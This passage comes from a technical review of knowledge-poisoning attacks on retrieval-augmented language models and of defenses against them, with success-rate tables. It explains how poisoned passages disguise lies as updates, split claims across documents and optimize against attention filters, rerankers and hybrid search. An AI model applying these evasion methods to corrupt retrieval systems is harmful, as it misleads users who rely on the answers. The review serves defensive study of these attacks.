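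Adding clean passages weakened the attack only slightly. With Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 88% of the time when the poisoned passage was one of five and 83% when it was one of 20. The clean passages support the correct answer, but the poisoned one already includes an explanation for why they would.

### Results with a memory check in place

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested AuthChain, CorruptRAG and DenialRAG against the defenses described above. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions, and the CorruptRAG results are for its rewritten variant.

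| Model | CorruptRAG: no defense | CorruptRAG: TrustRAG | CorruptRAG: Astute RAG | DenialRAG: no defense | DenialRAG: TrustRAG | DenialRAG: Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 70% | 51% | 89% | 53% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 88% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 66% | 20% | 84% | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 62% | 66% | 79% | 41% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 40% | 54% | 60% | 26% | 62% |
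| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 72% | 4% | 69% | 36% | 8% |

The best defensive result came from Astute RAG with GPT-5.2, which held every attack in the study to a success rate of 12% or less on all three question sets. The same defense did almost nothing with DeepSeek-V4-flash, though. On Natural Questions, Astute RAG cut AuthChain's success rate from 60% to 7% with GPT-5.2 but left it at 48% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. The skeptical version of InstructRAG also depended on the model, cutting DenialRAG's success rate from 79% to 18% with GPT-5-mini but only from 89% to 86% with Mistral 7B. So an operator can't assume that a published result for one of these defenses will hold with another model.

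The TrustRAG columns are weaker evidence. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that TrustRAG reduced the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage only from 49% to 43% with GPT-4o-mini, while Zhou and colleagues measured a drop from 39% to 4% with GPT-4o. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Zhurekbay and colleagues used string matching, which hid most of TrustRAG's benefit in Dahal and Xiong's tests. The two teams' versions of TrustRAG may also differ.

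Jung and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, and measured much lower attack success rates against TrustRAG on HotpotQA. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a single CorruptRAG passage succeeded 3.5% of the time, and none of the five attacks they tried exceeded 8.3%. With GPT-5.4-mini, CorruptRAG succeeded 19.4% of the time. TrustRAG's clustering filter doesn't depend on the answering model, so the difference between the two models probably comes from the second stage. Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't hard to fool in general, since CamoDocs, which doesn't copy the question, succeeded against it 72% of the time when the only defense was a filter for copied questions.

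None of these attacks searches for wording that gets past a particular memory check. ToxicRAG's revision step comes closest, but it tests drafts on a model with no defense. An attacker who could query the defended system and revise the passage would probably do better.

### Do stronger models resist better?

Without a defense, stronger models resist these attacks better on average. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared four cheaper models with four they class as frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). DenialRAG's average success rate was 83.5% on the cheaper models and 53.2% on the frontier models. AuthChain's fell from 73.9% to 49.3%.

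CorruptRAG fell much less, from 76.5% to 64.7%. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, it succeeded on 76% of Natural Questions targets, 91% of HotpotQA targets and 69% of MS-MARCO targets, compared with 44%, 44% and 31% for DenialRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a denial gives a strong model a specific claim to check, that the correct answer was always wrong. If the model knows the fact well, it can dismiss that claim. A claim that the answer is out of date is harder to dismiss, because the model can be certain that the answer was right when its training ended and still not know whether it is right today.

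The trend is also uneven, with DenialRAG's average success rate rising from 52.3% on GPT-4o to 69.3% on GPT-5.2, then falling to 39.7% on GPT-5.5. The study didn't test GPT-5.5 with a defense, and it reports only attack success, not how many questions each defended system answered correctly. GPT-5.2's low rates with Astute RAG may mean that it judges evidence well or that it mostly ignores the documents. Either would produce the same results on questions it can answer correctly without them.

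### The dilemma between updating and resisting

These results point to a more basic problem, which depends on three premises.

Retrieval helps most where the model's knowledge is missing or out of date, and Wang and colleagues' results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet support this. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and PopQA contains questions about obscure people and things.

| Questions | Correct without documents | Correct with plain RAG | Correct with Astute RAG |
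|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% |
| BioASQ | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
| PopQA | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% |

Plain retrieval lowered accuracy on the two general datasets and raised it by 6 to 8 percentage points on the two specialized ones. Retrieval also helps with questions about events after the model's training.

Checking retrieved text against a model's memory requires the model to have knowledge relevant to the question. If it has none, no conflict arises because there is nothing to compare the text with. If its knowledge is out of date, accurate new text will conflict with it just as false text would.

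**An attacker can make a lie look like an update.** CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG do this with one passage.

If all three premises hold, memory alone can't separate true updates from false ones on the questions where people most need retrieval. Suppose a system gets 1,000 questions about facts the model learned in training. Fifty of these facts have since changed, and a genuine article reports each change. An attacker plants false reports that 20 others have changed. The model's memory conflicts with the retrieved text in all 70 cases. A system that always answers from memory gets the 50 changed facts wrong, while one that always answers from the retrieved text gets the 20 targeted facts wrong. Changing the weight given to memory only trades one kind of error for the other. The operator also can't calculate the best weight, because it depends on how many false reports the attacker plants.

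The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a model can judge whether a change is plausible even if it can't know that the change happened. For example, it may know that cast lists of old films almost never change but that companies often replace their chief executives. Astute RAG's 80% success rate in conflicts shows that a model can do much better than always siding with memory or with the documents. But these were ordinary conflicts from web searches, and nobody had written a passage to explain them away. Part of that success also came from agreement between pages, and an attacker can imitate that agreement or outnumber the genuine pages.

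Three cases show how far the argument goes.

The cast of *Sense and Sensibility* was settled in 1995. If the model reliably recalls that Greg Wise played Willoughby, there is good reason for it to reject a story about rediscovered contracts. In the example with 1,000 questions, almost no settled facts like this have changed, so relying on memory would rarely lead the model to reject a true update. However, the model may recall a settled fact only weakly. The number of episodes in one season of *Chicago Fire* will never change either, but a model that only vaguely recalls 23 may accept a specific explanation for why it is 24.

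During Mira Murati's few days as OpenAI's interim CEO, a model trained earlier would still have named Sam Altman as CEO. A genuine report from those days and a planted one naming another OpenAI executive would both contradict the model's training data in the same way, and both would explain why older pages name Altman. The model's background knowledge might be enough to reject a report naming Tim Cook, but not one naming a plausible colleague. To tell the genuine report from the planted one, the system needs their dates, their sources or independent confirmation.

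Suppose an employee asks for the company's hotel allowance. The policy says $200 a night, but someone has added a memo saying that the limit is now $350. The model was never trained on these private documents, so it replies "I don't know" when asked to recall the answer. The check can then only compare the two documents, and the policy looks out of date, as it would after a real revision. NeoQA's invented news events create much the same situation for a model.

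### What the check still protects

The best argument for these defenses is that many important questions concern settled facts, such as a drug interaction that doctors have known about for decades. Without a check, retrieval can make a model wrong about things it knows. Wang and colleagues tested Claude on questions for which every retrieved passage was unhelpful. Plain RAG lowered its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points compared with using no documents, while Astute RAG, which includes such a check, kept it close to the no-document level.

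An operator could get the same protection for these questions by turning retrieval off. But a check doesn't require the system to know in advance which questions the model can answer alone. The system must still decide, for each conflict, whether the fact could have changed, and an attacker can use a false update to try to corrupt that decision.

Testing this requires true updates as well as false ones. For each planted report of a change, a tester could add a genuine report of a similar change that happened after the model's training, written in the same style and length. If the system rejects 90% of the false updates and 85% of the true ones, it is mostly refusing to update. If it rejects 90% of the false updates but only 10% of the true ones, it is using some information beyond its memory, and the tester can find out what that is and whether an attacker could fake it.

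## Filters that read the model's attention and activations

Some defenses examine the model's internal calculations while it answers. This requires no knowledge of the topic, so they can be used for facts the model never learned, such as a company's hotel allowance, where a memory check can't help. Several of them use attention, the weights a language model gives to all earlier tokens when it writes a new one. A token's weight determines how much it contributes to the calculation. If one passage out of ten receives a large share of the attention, it may be steering the answer.

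### A game for measuring stealth

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, define how well hidden an attack is with a game:

1. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves k passages from the clean database.
2. The attacker, who knows the whole system, plants up to ε · k poisoned passages, and the arbiter retrieves again. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the attacker gets one passage.
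3. The arbiter shows the defender both retrieved sets in random order. The defender wins by picking the corrupted one.

Guessing wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is |Pr(defender wins) − 1/2|. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with feasible computing time has an advantage above τ. A single such defender with an advantage above τ therefore proves that the attack isn't τ-stealthy, but failing to reach that advantage proves little, because another defender might reach it.

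The game is easier than an operator's job because the defender can compare the set with a clean one for the same question. An operator sees only one set and has to decide whether it looks unusual.

### Attention shares and their variance

A model calculates attention in many layers, each with several separate sets of weights. Choudhary and colleagues average all of these into one table A, where A[i, j] is the attention from answer token i to input token j. The score of a passage z is

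Score_α(z) = Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ Top_α(z)} A[i, j],

where Top_α(z) contains the α tokens of the passage that receive the most attention. Dividing this by the total for all retrieved passages gives the normalized passage attention score, which is the passage's share of the attention. They try α = 5, α = 10 and all tokens. A small α keeps a long passage from scoring high merely because it has more tokens.

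One example question is how many of the six central towers of the Sagrada Familia are complete. The correct answer is 5, but a poisoned passage gives it as 3. With Llama 2, single tokens in the poisoned passage, such as "3" and "6", each received more attention than many entire clean passages.

The variance of the shares measures how unevenly the model spreads its attention. With ten passages, the average share is always 10%.

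| Shares of the ten passages | Variance |
|---|---|
| Five at 9%, five at 11% | (5 · 1² + 5 · 1²) / 10 = 1 |
| One at 28%, nine at 8% | (18² + 9 · 2²) / 10 = 36 |

In the game, the defender picks the set with the higher variance, but to filter a single set, the operator needs a threshold. Choudhary and colleagues measured the variance of clean sets from RealTimeQA with Llama 2 and set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean, at 26.2. They used the same threshold for every model and question set.

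The filter first sorts the passages by attention, because models pay slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt. If the variance is above the threshold, it removes the passage with the largest share, runs the model again on the rest and recalculates the variance. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed a fraction ε of the passages. In the second row of the table, it would remove the passage with 28% of the attention, and the other nine would then have about 11% each.

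The operator has to choose ε in advance. With the default of 0.1 and ten passages, the filter can remove only one.

### Results without adaptation

Choudhary and colleagues tested five models on Natural Questions and on short-answer and multiple-choice versions of RealTimeQA. They used ten Google results per question, one of them poisoned. Among attacks that worked without a defense, the defender picked the corrupted set 78% of the time on average, for an advantage of 0.28. The rate ranged from 41%, which is worse than guessing, to 99%.

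The table shows the filter's results on the short-answer questions, with a PoisonedRAG passage and attention summed over all tokens. GPT-4o's attention isn't public, so its row uses attention from Mistral 7B. RobustRAG is the version that votes on keywords.

| Model | ASR: no defense | ASR: RobustRAG | ASR: attention filter | Accuracy under attack: RobustRAG | Accuracy under attack: attention filter |
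|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 6% | 9% | 55% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 5% | 7% | 53% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 6% | 6% | 57% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 17% | 3% | 9% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 4% | 9% | 63% | 61% |

The filter lets slightly more attacks through than RobustRAG but usually preserves more correct answers. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 4% to 6% on average. It removed a passage from about 24% of clean retrieved sets, but losing one of ten clean passages rarely changes the answer.

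The filter's success against PoisonedRAG probably comes partly from how the poisoned passages were built. To make the attack stronger, the researchers repeated the poisoned text within each passage, which made it about twice as long as a clean one. Averaged over the four open models and three question sets, the defender picked the corrupted set 82% of the time when it counted all tokens but 67% when it counted only the top five. For prompt injections, which were about as long as clean passages, the rates were 81% and 86%. Choudhary and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the filter's effectiveness. Their argument is convincing for prompt injections but less so for PoisonedRAG.

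### The adaptive attack

Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter by searching for a passage that minimizes

L₁ + λ · L₂,

a version of the general adaptive objective. L₁ is low when the model gives the attacker's answer, and L₂ is the variance of the attention shares. Deleting the words that match the false answer would lower the variance but also weaken the attack, so the search looks for replacements that keep both terms low. It starts from a PoisonedRAG passage and runs for 100 steps, using either GCG, a gradient method that swaps tokens, or AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm. The attacker has full access to the model and knows the exact clean passages.

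The experiments used 20 questions per dataset, mainly ones on which earlier attacks had worked, and a filter that counts all tokens. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Model and search method | RealTimeQA, multiple choice | RealTimeQA, short answers | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GCG | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 25% | 25% | 35% |
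| Mistral 7B, AutoDAN | 20% | 15% | 25% |

The average is 22.08% and the maximum is 35%, or seven of 20 questions. Counting only the better method for each model and question set gives a fairer average of at least 27%.

Choudhary and colleagues point out that these rates are still below those without a defense. But the rates without a defense come from all 100 questions in each set, including many on which the attack never worked, while the 20 questions were mostly vulnerable. The filter therefore probably did better than this comparison suggests and stopped most attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

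On the other hand, the adaptive attack was weak. Its best success rates against Llama 2 were 30% on the short-answer questions and 10% on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG, which also plants one passage but isn't designed to evade the filter, reached 39% and 22%. The samples differ, but an adaptive attack that does worse than a static one doesn't show the filter's limits. An obvious improvement would be to start the search from a CorruptRAG passage.

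Changing α doesn't solve the problem. When the filter counted only the top five tokens, CorruptRAG's success rate on the short-answer questions fell from 39% to 15%, but on the multiple-choice questions it rose from 19% to 40%.

### Does influence have to leave a trace?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that attackers face a fundamental trade-off between influence and stealth. If a few poisoned passages change the answer, they must have unusual influence, which must leave a trace that a defender can look for. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

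The claim about influence rests on a strong argument. If nine passages say that Sam Altman runs OpenAI, one says Tim Cook, and the model answers Cook, then that one passage has clearly outweighed the other nine. The argument assumes that the poisoned passages are a minority, since no defense that relies only on the text can withstand a poisoned majority. It also assumes that the clean passages agree and that at least two of them support the right answer.

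That last assumption can fail in practice, since most of the search results in Wang and colleagues' study didn't directly contain the answer. If only one clean passage contains the answer, that passage must have unusual influence for the model to answer correctly, and the filter may remove it. Choudhary and colleagues list this as a limitation of the filter.

The link between a text's influence on an answer and the model's attention to that text has only been observed, not established as a rule. The study that reported this says explicitly that attention doesn't measure what causes an answer, and that the concentration of attention is a side effect of attacks that weren't designed to avoid it. Two other studies suggest that a text's influence doesn't always match the attention it receives.

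Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found concentrated attention even where the poison had failed to change the answer. Their detector, D-SCAN, calculates each passage's attention per token, converts the results into shares w_k that add up to 1, and measures their entropy,

H = −Σ w_k · log w_k.

H is 1.61 for five passages at 0.2 each, and 1.23 for one at 0.6 and four at 0.1. A linear classifier combines H with other attention statistics. D-SCAN detected successful attacks more reliably than failed ones, so attention has some connection with influence. But a passage that attracts attention without changing the answer must do so for another reason, such as its wording. Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned passages in that test were longer than the clean ones, so length may also have contributed to D-SCAN's results.

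The opposite case is influence with little trace. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, split the false claim between two passages. One makes a false statement about something the user didn't ask about, the other connects it to the question, and the model draws the false conclusion itself. With two poisoned passages among ten and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the answering model, the results against the attention filter were:

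| Questions | PoisonedRAG: no defense | PoisonedRAG: attention filter | InceptionRAG: no defense | InceptionRAG: attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32% | 17% | 88% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 76% | 49% | 90% | 75% |
| MS-MARCO | 51% | 37% | 83% | 60% |

The attack depends on both passages, so a filter that removed either one should usually have broken it. The high success rates suggest that the filter often removed neither. The attack works partly because the attacker also adds phrases that make the passages look authoritative. Without those phrases, the success rate on Natural Questions with no defense was 42%. Answering from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, also weakened the attack, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA.

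Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a defender can find the trace efficiently. They ask whether an attacker could deliberately build an attack whose trace exists in principle but takes an infeasible amount of computation to detect. Their filter detects several existing attacks with little computation, but a fundamental trade-off would help defenders only if every successful attack could be detected efficiently, and their results don't establish that.

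### What a larger attack budget might change

An attacker who plants more passages can spread the influence among them. Suppose m of ten passages are poisoned and have equal shares, and the clean passages also have equal shares. If each poisoned passage is d percentage points above the average of 10%, the variance is

m · d² / (10 − m).

Setting this equal to the threshold of 26.2 gives the most attention that the poisoned passages can receive before the filter removes anything.

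| Poisoned passages among ten | Largest share of each | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 16% | 65% |

Four poisoned passages can therefore receive almost two thirds of the attention even though they are a minority. Consistent with this, unadapted PoisonedRAG passages succeeded against the filter about 33% of the time on the multiple-choice questions when four of the ten passages were poisoned. An operator who had set ε for one poisoned passage would do worse, because the filter would stop after removing one passage.

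The adaptive attack also involved little searching, even though it took an average of 6,200 to 18,600 seconds (about two to five hours) per question, depending on the setting. Choudhary and colleagues call this impractical at scale, which is fair for an attacker with thousands of questions, but five hours on a single graphics processor is not much for someone who wants to change the answer to one valuable question. They don't report how success grew with the number of steps, so the success rate might have leveled off by step 100 or still been rising.

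Evading the filter may not take hours. InceptionRAG runs one search per dataset, which took about 40 minutes with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and reuses the result for many questions. It then needs at most 25 queries per question. If the filter blocks a passage pair, the attacker uses up to ten of those queries to try other phrases that might get past it. The attack doesn't require gradients or access to the model's attention.

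A well-informed attacker might therefore exceed the 35%. The figure also doesn't estimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve, since few attackers know exactly which clean passages the system will retrieve.

### RevPRAG: classifying activations

*RevPRAG* trains a classifier on examples to detect poisoning from the model's activations, so it doesn't require a theory of what poisoning looks like inside the model. The classifier uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. By that point the model has processed the question and all the passages, so these activations summarize the whole input.

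The system collects the activations from every layer and puts them through a small neural network, which turns them into a vector. Training uses three examples at a time: an anchor a, an example p of the same kind (both clean or both poisoned), and an example n of the other kind. The loss is

max(0, Dist(a, p) − Dist(a, n) + margin).

With a margin of 1, distances of 0.5 and 2 give a loss of zero. Distances of 0.5 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.7, so training pushes the two kinds further apart. The system gives a new answer the label of the nearest of 100 labeled examples.

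On five open models and three question sets, it detected 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers. The false-positive rate was mostly between 1% and 3%, but reached 7.5% with one combination of model and retriever. Unlike a clustering filter, it also works when only one of the five retrieved passages is poisoned, detecting 97% to 99% of poisoned answers in that case.

These numbers come from an easy comparison between correct answers based on accurate passages and cases in which the model gave the attacker's answer. The data leaves out ordinary mistakes based on clean passages, as well as attacks that failed. When Ren and colleagues retested RevPRAG on three sets of questions that require several passages, with two of five passages poisoned, its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for their own method, D-SCAN. Their retest deserves some caution because they were evaluating a competing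 method and included failed attacks, which RevPRAG wasn't trained to detect. Still, the drop is large enough that an operator shouldn't expect 98% detection on a different kind of question.

Neither team tried an adaptive attack. *RevPRAG* acknowledges in its ethics statement that publishing the code could lead to one and suggests adding more internal signals in response. Such an attack would be simple to test. An attacker with a copy of the model could minimize the answer loss together with the distance the classifier uses, measured from a poisoned answer's vector to the nearest clean example. The method also flags only the answer, so the operator still has to work out which passage caused the problem.

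### Blocking attention between passages

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) describes a defense that changes the model's attention instead of measuring it. Normally, the tokens of each passage can attend to all earlier passages, so a poisoned passage can alter how the model represents the clean ones that follow. The defense blocks this with a mask that sets the attention between different passages to zero. The question and the answer come after the passages and can still attend to all of them. The defense needs no training and removes no passages, but the operator must be able to change the model's attention, which rules out models available only through an API.

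The table shows the ASR of PoisonedRAG passages with Llama 3 8B, measured by string matching.

| Poisoned passages | HotpotQA: ordinary | HotpotQA: masked | TriviaQA: ordinary | TriviaQA: masked | Natural Questions: ordinary | Natural Questions: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68% | 41% | 47% | 20% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 of 10 | 66% | 28% | 41% | 11% | 36% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 77% | 63% | 62% | 46% | 52% | 39% |
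| 3 of 10 | 82% | 67% | 66% | 49% | 55% | 43% |

The mask helps most against a single poisoned passage, where clustering filters are weakest. With two or three poisoned passages, most attacks that succeed without the mask still succeed with it. Stopping an attack also doesn't always produce a correct answer. With one poisoned passage out of five on Natural Questions, the mask lowered the ASR by 24 percentage points but raised accuracy by only four, because the model often gave a different wrong answer.

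Dekel and colleagues tested their explanation by having the model answer from its internal representation of one clean passage at a time. The first token of the correct answer had an average probability of 4.9% when the model had processed the passage with ordinary attention and 6.0% with the mask. This supports the idea that poison damages the representation of clean passages, but the difference is small and may not explain the whole drop in the ASR.

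The mask reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. On HotpotQA questions with only the relevant documents in the prompt, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% with Llama and by 3 to 6 percentage points with two other models. Brief training on 1,000 examples more than made up for the loss. But the comparison was with ordinary models that had received no such training, so some of the gain may come from practice on HotpotQA questions. The researchers tested the retrained models only on clean documents, so it isn't known whether retraining weakens the protection.

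They also tried two attacks that they call adaptive. In one, the attacker sees the clean passages and writes a poisoned passage that overlaps with them. In the other, the attacker sees the system's previous answer and revises the passage to contradict it. On Natural Questions with five passages, the two attacks succeeded 17.8% and 17.4% of the time, compared with 17% for the ordinary attack. These small gains more likely reflect weak attacks than a robust defense, because GPT-4o wrote the passages without any search for wording that works when the mask is applied.

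An optimized attack would be easier to set up against the mask than against a filter. The mask doesn't produce a suspicion score, so the attacker doesn't need a detection penalty or a λ to weight it. The attacker can run an ordinary gradient search on the masked model and minimize the answer loss alone. In Dekel and colleagues' tests, even crude selection helped. Attacks succeeded 23% of the time when the attacker chose, from five finished passages, the one most similar to the clean passages, compared with 15% for the least similar one.

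## Rewriting, reranking, source checks and combined defenses

An operator can also defend a RAG system by changing how documents reach the model or by deciding whose documents to accept, neither of which requires judging the text of each passage. Many systems already split documents, combine two kinds of search and rerank the results to improve ordinary answers, so any protection from these steps would require nothing extra from their operators.

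### Chunking and reranking

Most poisoning experiments plant a short passage that the system stores in one piece. A real system cuts a planted web page into chunks and often reranks the chunks it retrieves. Nie and colleagues measured how much these steps weaken an attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with GPT-4o. RAG Paradox is a black-box attack. Joint-GCG optimizes a passage against the retriever and the answering model together. CRCP is Nie and colleagues' attack, designed for the full pipeline.

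| Attack | Natural Questions: search only | Natural Questions: chunking and reranking | HotpotQA: search only | HotpotQA: chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% | 88% | 17% |
| RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% | 94% | 35% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% | 93% | 92% |

Chunking can split a poisoned document so that no single chunk resembles the question as closely as the whole did. Nie and colleagues measure this by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.32 with 128-character chunks (about 20 words) and about 0.7 with 512-character chunks. CRCP's success rates in the table match its rates with 512-character chunks, so the older attacks were probably tested with chunks of that size too. If so, reranking caused most of the drop. A reranker scores a chunk higher if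 it answers the question by itself, so text optimized only for vector similarity ranks lower.

CRCP starts from a draft by GPT-4o and replaces tokens to maximize

λ₁ · L_ret + λ₂ · L_rr + λ₃ · L_coh − λ₄ · L_bound.

- L_ret is the similarity to the question, averaged over several chunk sizes because the attacker doesn't know which one the operator uses.
- L_rr is the score from a reranker of the same type as the operator's.
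- L_coh measures how closely the words within a chunk relate to the question.
- L_bound measures how much the similarity changes when the chunk boundaries move at random.

With L_ret alone, the attack succeeded 14% of the time on Natural Questions, about as often as PoisonedRAG. Removing one term at a time from the objective gave success rates of 56% without the reranker term, 43% without the coherence term, and 61% without the boundary term. Chunking and reranking therefore stop most attacks that ignore them, but they barely reduce the success of an attacker who includes them in the objective.

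Late chunking helped a little. This method embeds the whole document before dividing it, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With 128-character chunks, CRCP succeeded 70% to 77% of the time under late chunking and 80% to 86% under ordinary chunking. With 512-character chunks, the difference nearly disappeared.

### A model trained to write durable poison

CRCP runs a new search for each document. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write poison for a pipeline the attacker can neither see nor query. The reward is high if the text is similar to the question, if a stand-in model gives the false answer after reading it, if both still hold when someone rewords the question, and if the text has low perplexity. The similarity score combines shared keywords with an average over three embedding models,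 so the poison doesn't depend on one retrieval method.

To prepare the model for chunking, the researchers cut each text at a random point during training and used the reward of whichever part did better,

max( R(beginning), R(end) ).

The model therefore learns to write text that still works after a cut.

Hu and colleagues planted one text of about 31 words per question inside a longer document. The target system split documents into 128-token chunks and gave the best three chunks to the answering model. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B, the Confundo attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best earlier attack. Without training for chunking and rewording, Confundo's success rate fell to 59%.

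Rewording weakened Confundo only moderately, as it had with PoisonedRAG. The attack succeeded 81% of the time when the system reworded the question, 76% when it reworded the retrieved passages, and 73% when it reworded both.

With a reranker, Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time and AuthChain 55%. The reranker had a much smaller effect than the one Nie and colleagues tested, probably because Hu and colleagues' reranker mainly reordered passages that the model would read anyway, while Nie and colleagues' reranker chose which chunks the model saw. An operator relying on a reranker for protection should therefore retrieve many more candidates than the model will read.

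The success rates may be lower for widely covered facts. Some of the questions ask about a passing detail in a story, such as which team has the ball, so few genuine chunks can contradict the poisoned text. Confundo's texts repeat the false answer and the question's words several times in a few lines. A filter such as FilterRAG, which measures how densely such words occur, might catch them. Hu and colleagues tested only perplexity, reranking and rewording.

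### Hybrid search

Hybrid search adds a keyword score to the vector score. If v and b are the two scores of a document, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the question at hand, the combined score is

α · v + (1 − α) · b.

Suppose hybrid search gives the vector score v a weight of α = 0.7 and the keyword score b a weight of 0.3. A poisoned document optimized only for vector search, with v = 0.95 and b = 0.1, scores 0.695 in total. A genuine article with v = 0.7 and b = 0.8 scores 0.73 and ranks higher. If the attacker also adds the question's keywords and reaches 0.9 on both scores, the poisoned document totals 0.9 and outranks the genuine article. Black-box PoisonedRAG copies the question into the poisoned document, which supplies all the keywords, so hybrid search should do little against it.

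In *Semantic Chameleon*, hybrid search stopped the original attack but not a version adapted to hybrid search. The attack plants two documents that must both reach the top results, and the adapted version achieved this in all 25 trials. A stricter measure also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless questions. By this measure, the adapted attack succeeded 20% to 44% of the time against hybrid search, while the original succeeded only 6% of the time against plain vector search. However, the adapted attack competed with only 2,000 documents, compared with 67,941 for the original.

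The adapted attack succeeded most often (44%) when keywords made up 70% of the score and least often (20%) when they made up 30%. A keyword weight of 30% also stopped every unadapted attack, so the results favor it over the paper's recommendation of at least 50%.

A small test on a network security vendor's archive of 156,777 documents shows how much can depend on keeping the embedding model secret. Poisoned documents optimized for other collections did not reach the results in any of three scenarios, but those optimized with the archive's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three. Because that model is public, an attacker who learned or guessed its name could optimize documents the same way.

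### Checking who wrote a document

In the experiments above, the poison is already in the document store. Source checks are meant to keep it out or give it less weight. Xu and colleagues found four defenses at this stage. D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers record where documents come from, and RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?* trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. RA-RAG works at the search stage and weights sources by their credibility.

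| Measure | What it does | What the attacker must now do |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Show who supplied a document and whether anyone has altered it | Take over a trusted account or signing key, or get a trusted author to repeat the lie |
| Per-source trust | Gives reliable sources more weight | Take over a trusted source, build up trust with accurate articles, or create many sources |
| Control over who may add documents | Blocks uploads from outsiders | Get an insider's account, or use an open route such as a support ticket |
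| Tracing and removal | Finds and deletes poison after a bad answer | Plant new text after each removal |

There is very little evidence on how hard the steps in the last column are. Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as examples of the few defenses tested against an attacker who knows the defense. RAGShield compares numerical claims across sources and over time. Neither test measured how hard it is to steal an account or build a reputation.

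The protection that per-source trust provides depends on how much weight an attacker's sites can get. Suppose three established sites with a weight of 0.9 each support the correct answer, for a total of 2.7. If new sites start with a weight of 0.1, an attacker needs 28 of them to outvote the established sites. With a starting weight of 0.3, ten are enough. A starting weight of zero makes new sites useless to the attacker, but the system also ignores every honest new site. A patient attacker could publish accurate articles until each site has a weight of 0.9 and would then need only four. For an obscure question with one genuine source, two would be enough. If the system estimates trust from how often sources agree, the attacker's sites can also raise one another's scores.

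Provenance shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. An honest employee can copy a false figure from the web into a properly signed document. Still, provenance can settle some conflicts that the text alone can't. In the planted memo example about hotel allowances, the operator could record that only the human resources department sets the limit. The system could then ignore a memo from anyone else, however convincing, and the attacker would need access to that department's account or its cooperation.

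### Keeping retrieved text away from the final model

Information-flow control limits which parts of a system may read untrusted text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, apply it to RAG by dividing the work among four components, each run by a language model:

1. An extractor reads the passages and reduces them to short claims, each with an entity, a relation, an object and a source.
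2. An auditor sees only these claims and gives each a risk score.
3. A gate decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question.
4. A synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims without seeing any passage.

The risk score is

R = I · (1 − S),

where I measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same entity from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims with a score above 0.65 and approves those with a score of 0.45 or less.

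The extraction step should remove persuasive wording and hidden instructions, but it can still pass on a false claim. Suppose I is 0.8 for every claim. If one planted document contradicts four genuine ones, its claim has S = 0 and R = 0.8, so the auditor rejects it. If four planted documents contradict one genuine document, each planted claim has S = 0.75 and R = 0.2, so the auditor approves it. The auditor then rejects the genuine claim, which has R = 0.8.

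In the main test, with about 50 questions from each of five datasets, the attack success rate averaged 27.5% without a defense, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. It is unclear how many documents the attacker planted per question. Yu and colleagues describe one, but they also count 238 retrieved poisoned documents for 50 questions on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

The SciFact result also varied with the sample. The ASR was 2% on the original 50 questions but 46.9% on 100 new ones, where it was 65.3% without a defense. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to more poisoned documents that agreed with one another. When the auditor also judged whether each claim was plausible given the model's own knowledge, the ASR fell to 26.5%. Because this check relies on what the model already knows, it helps least with new or private facts.

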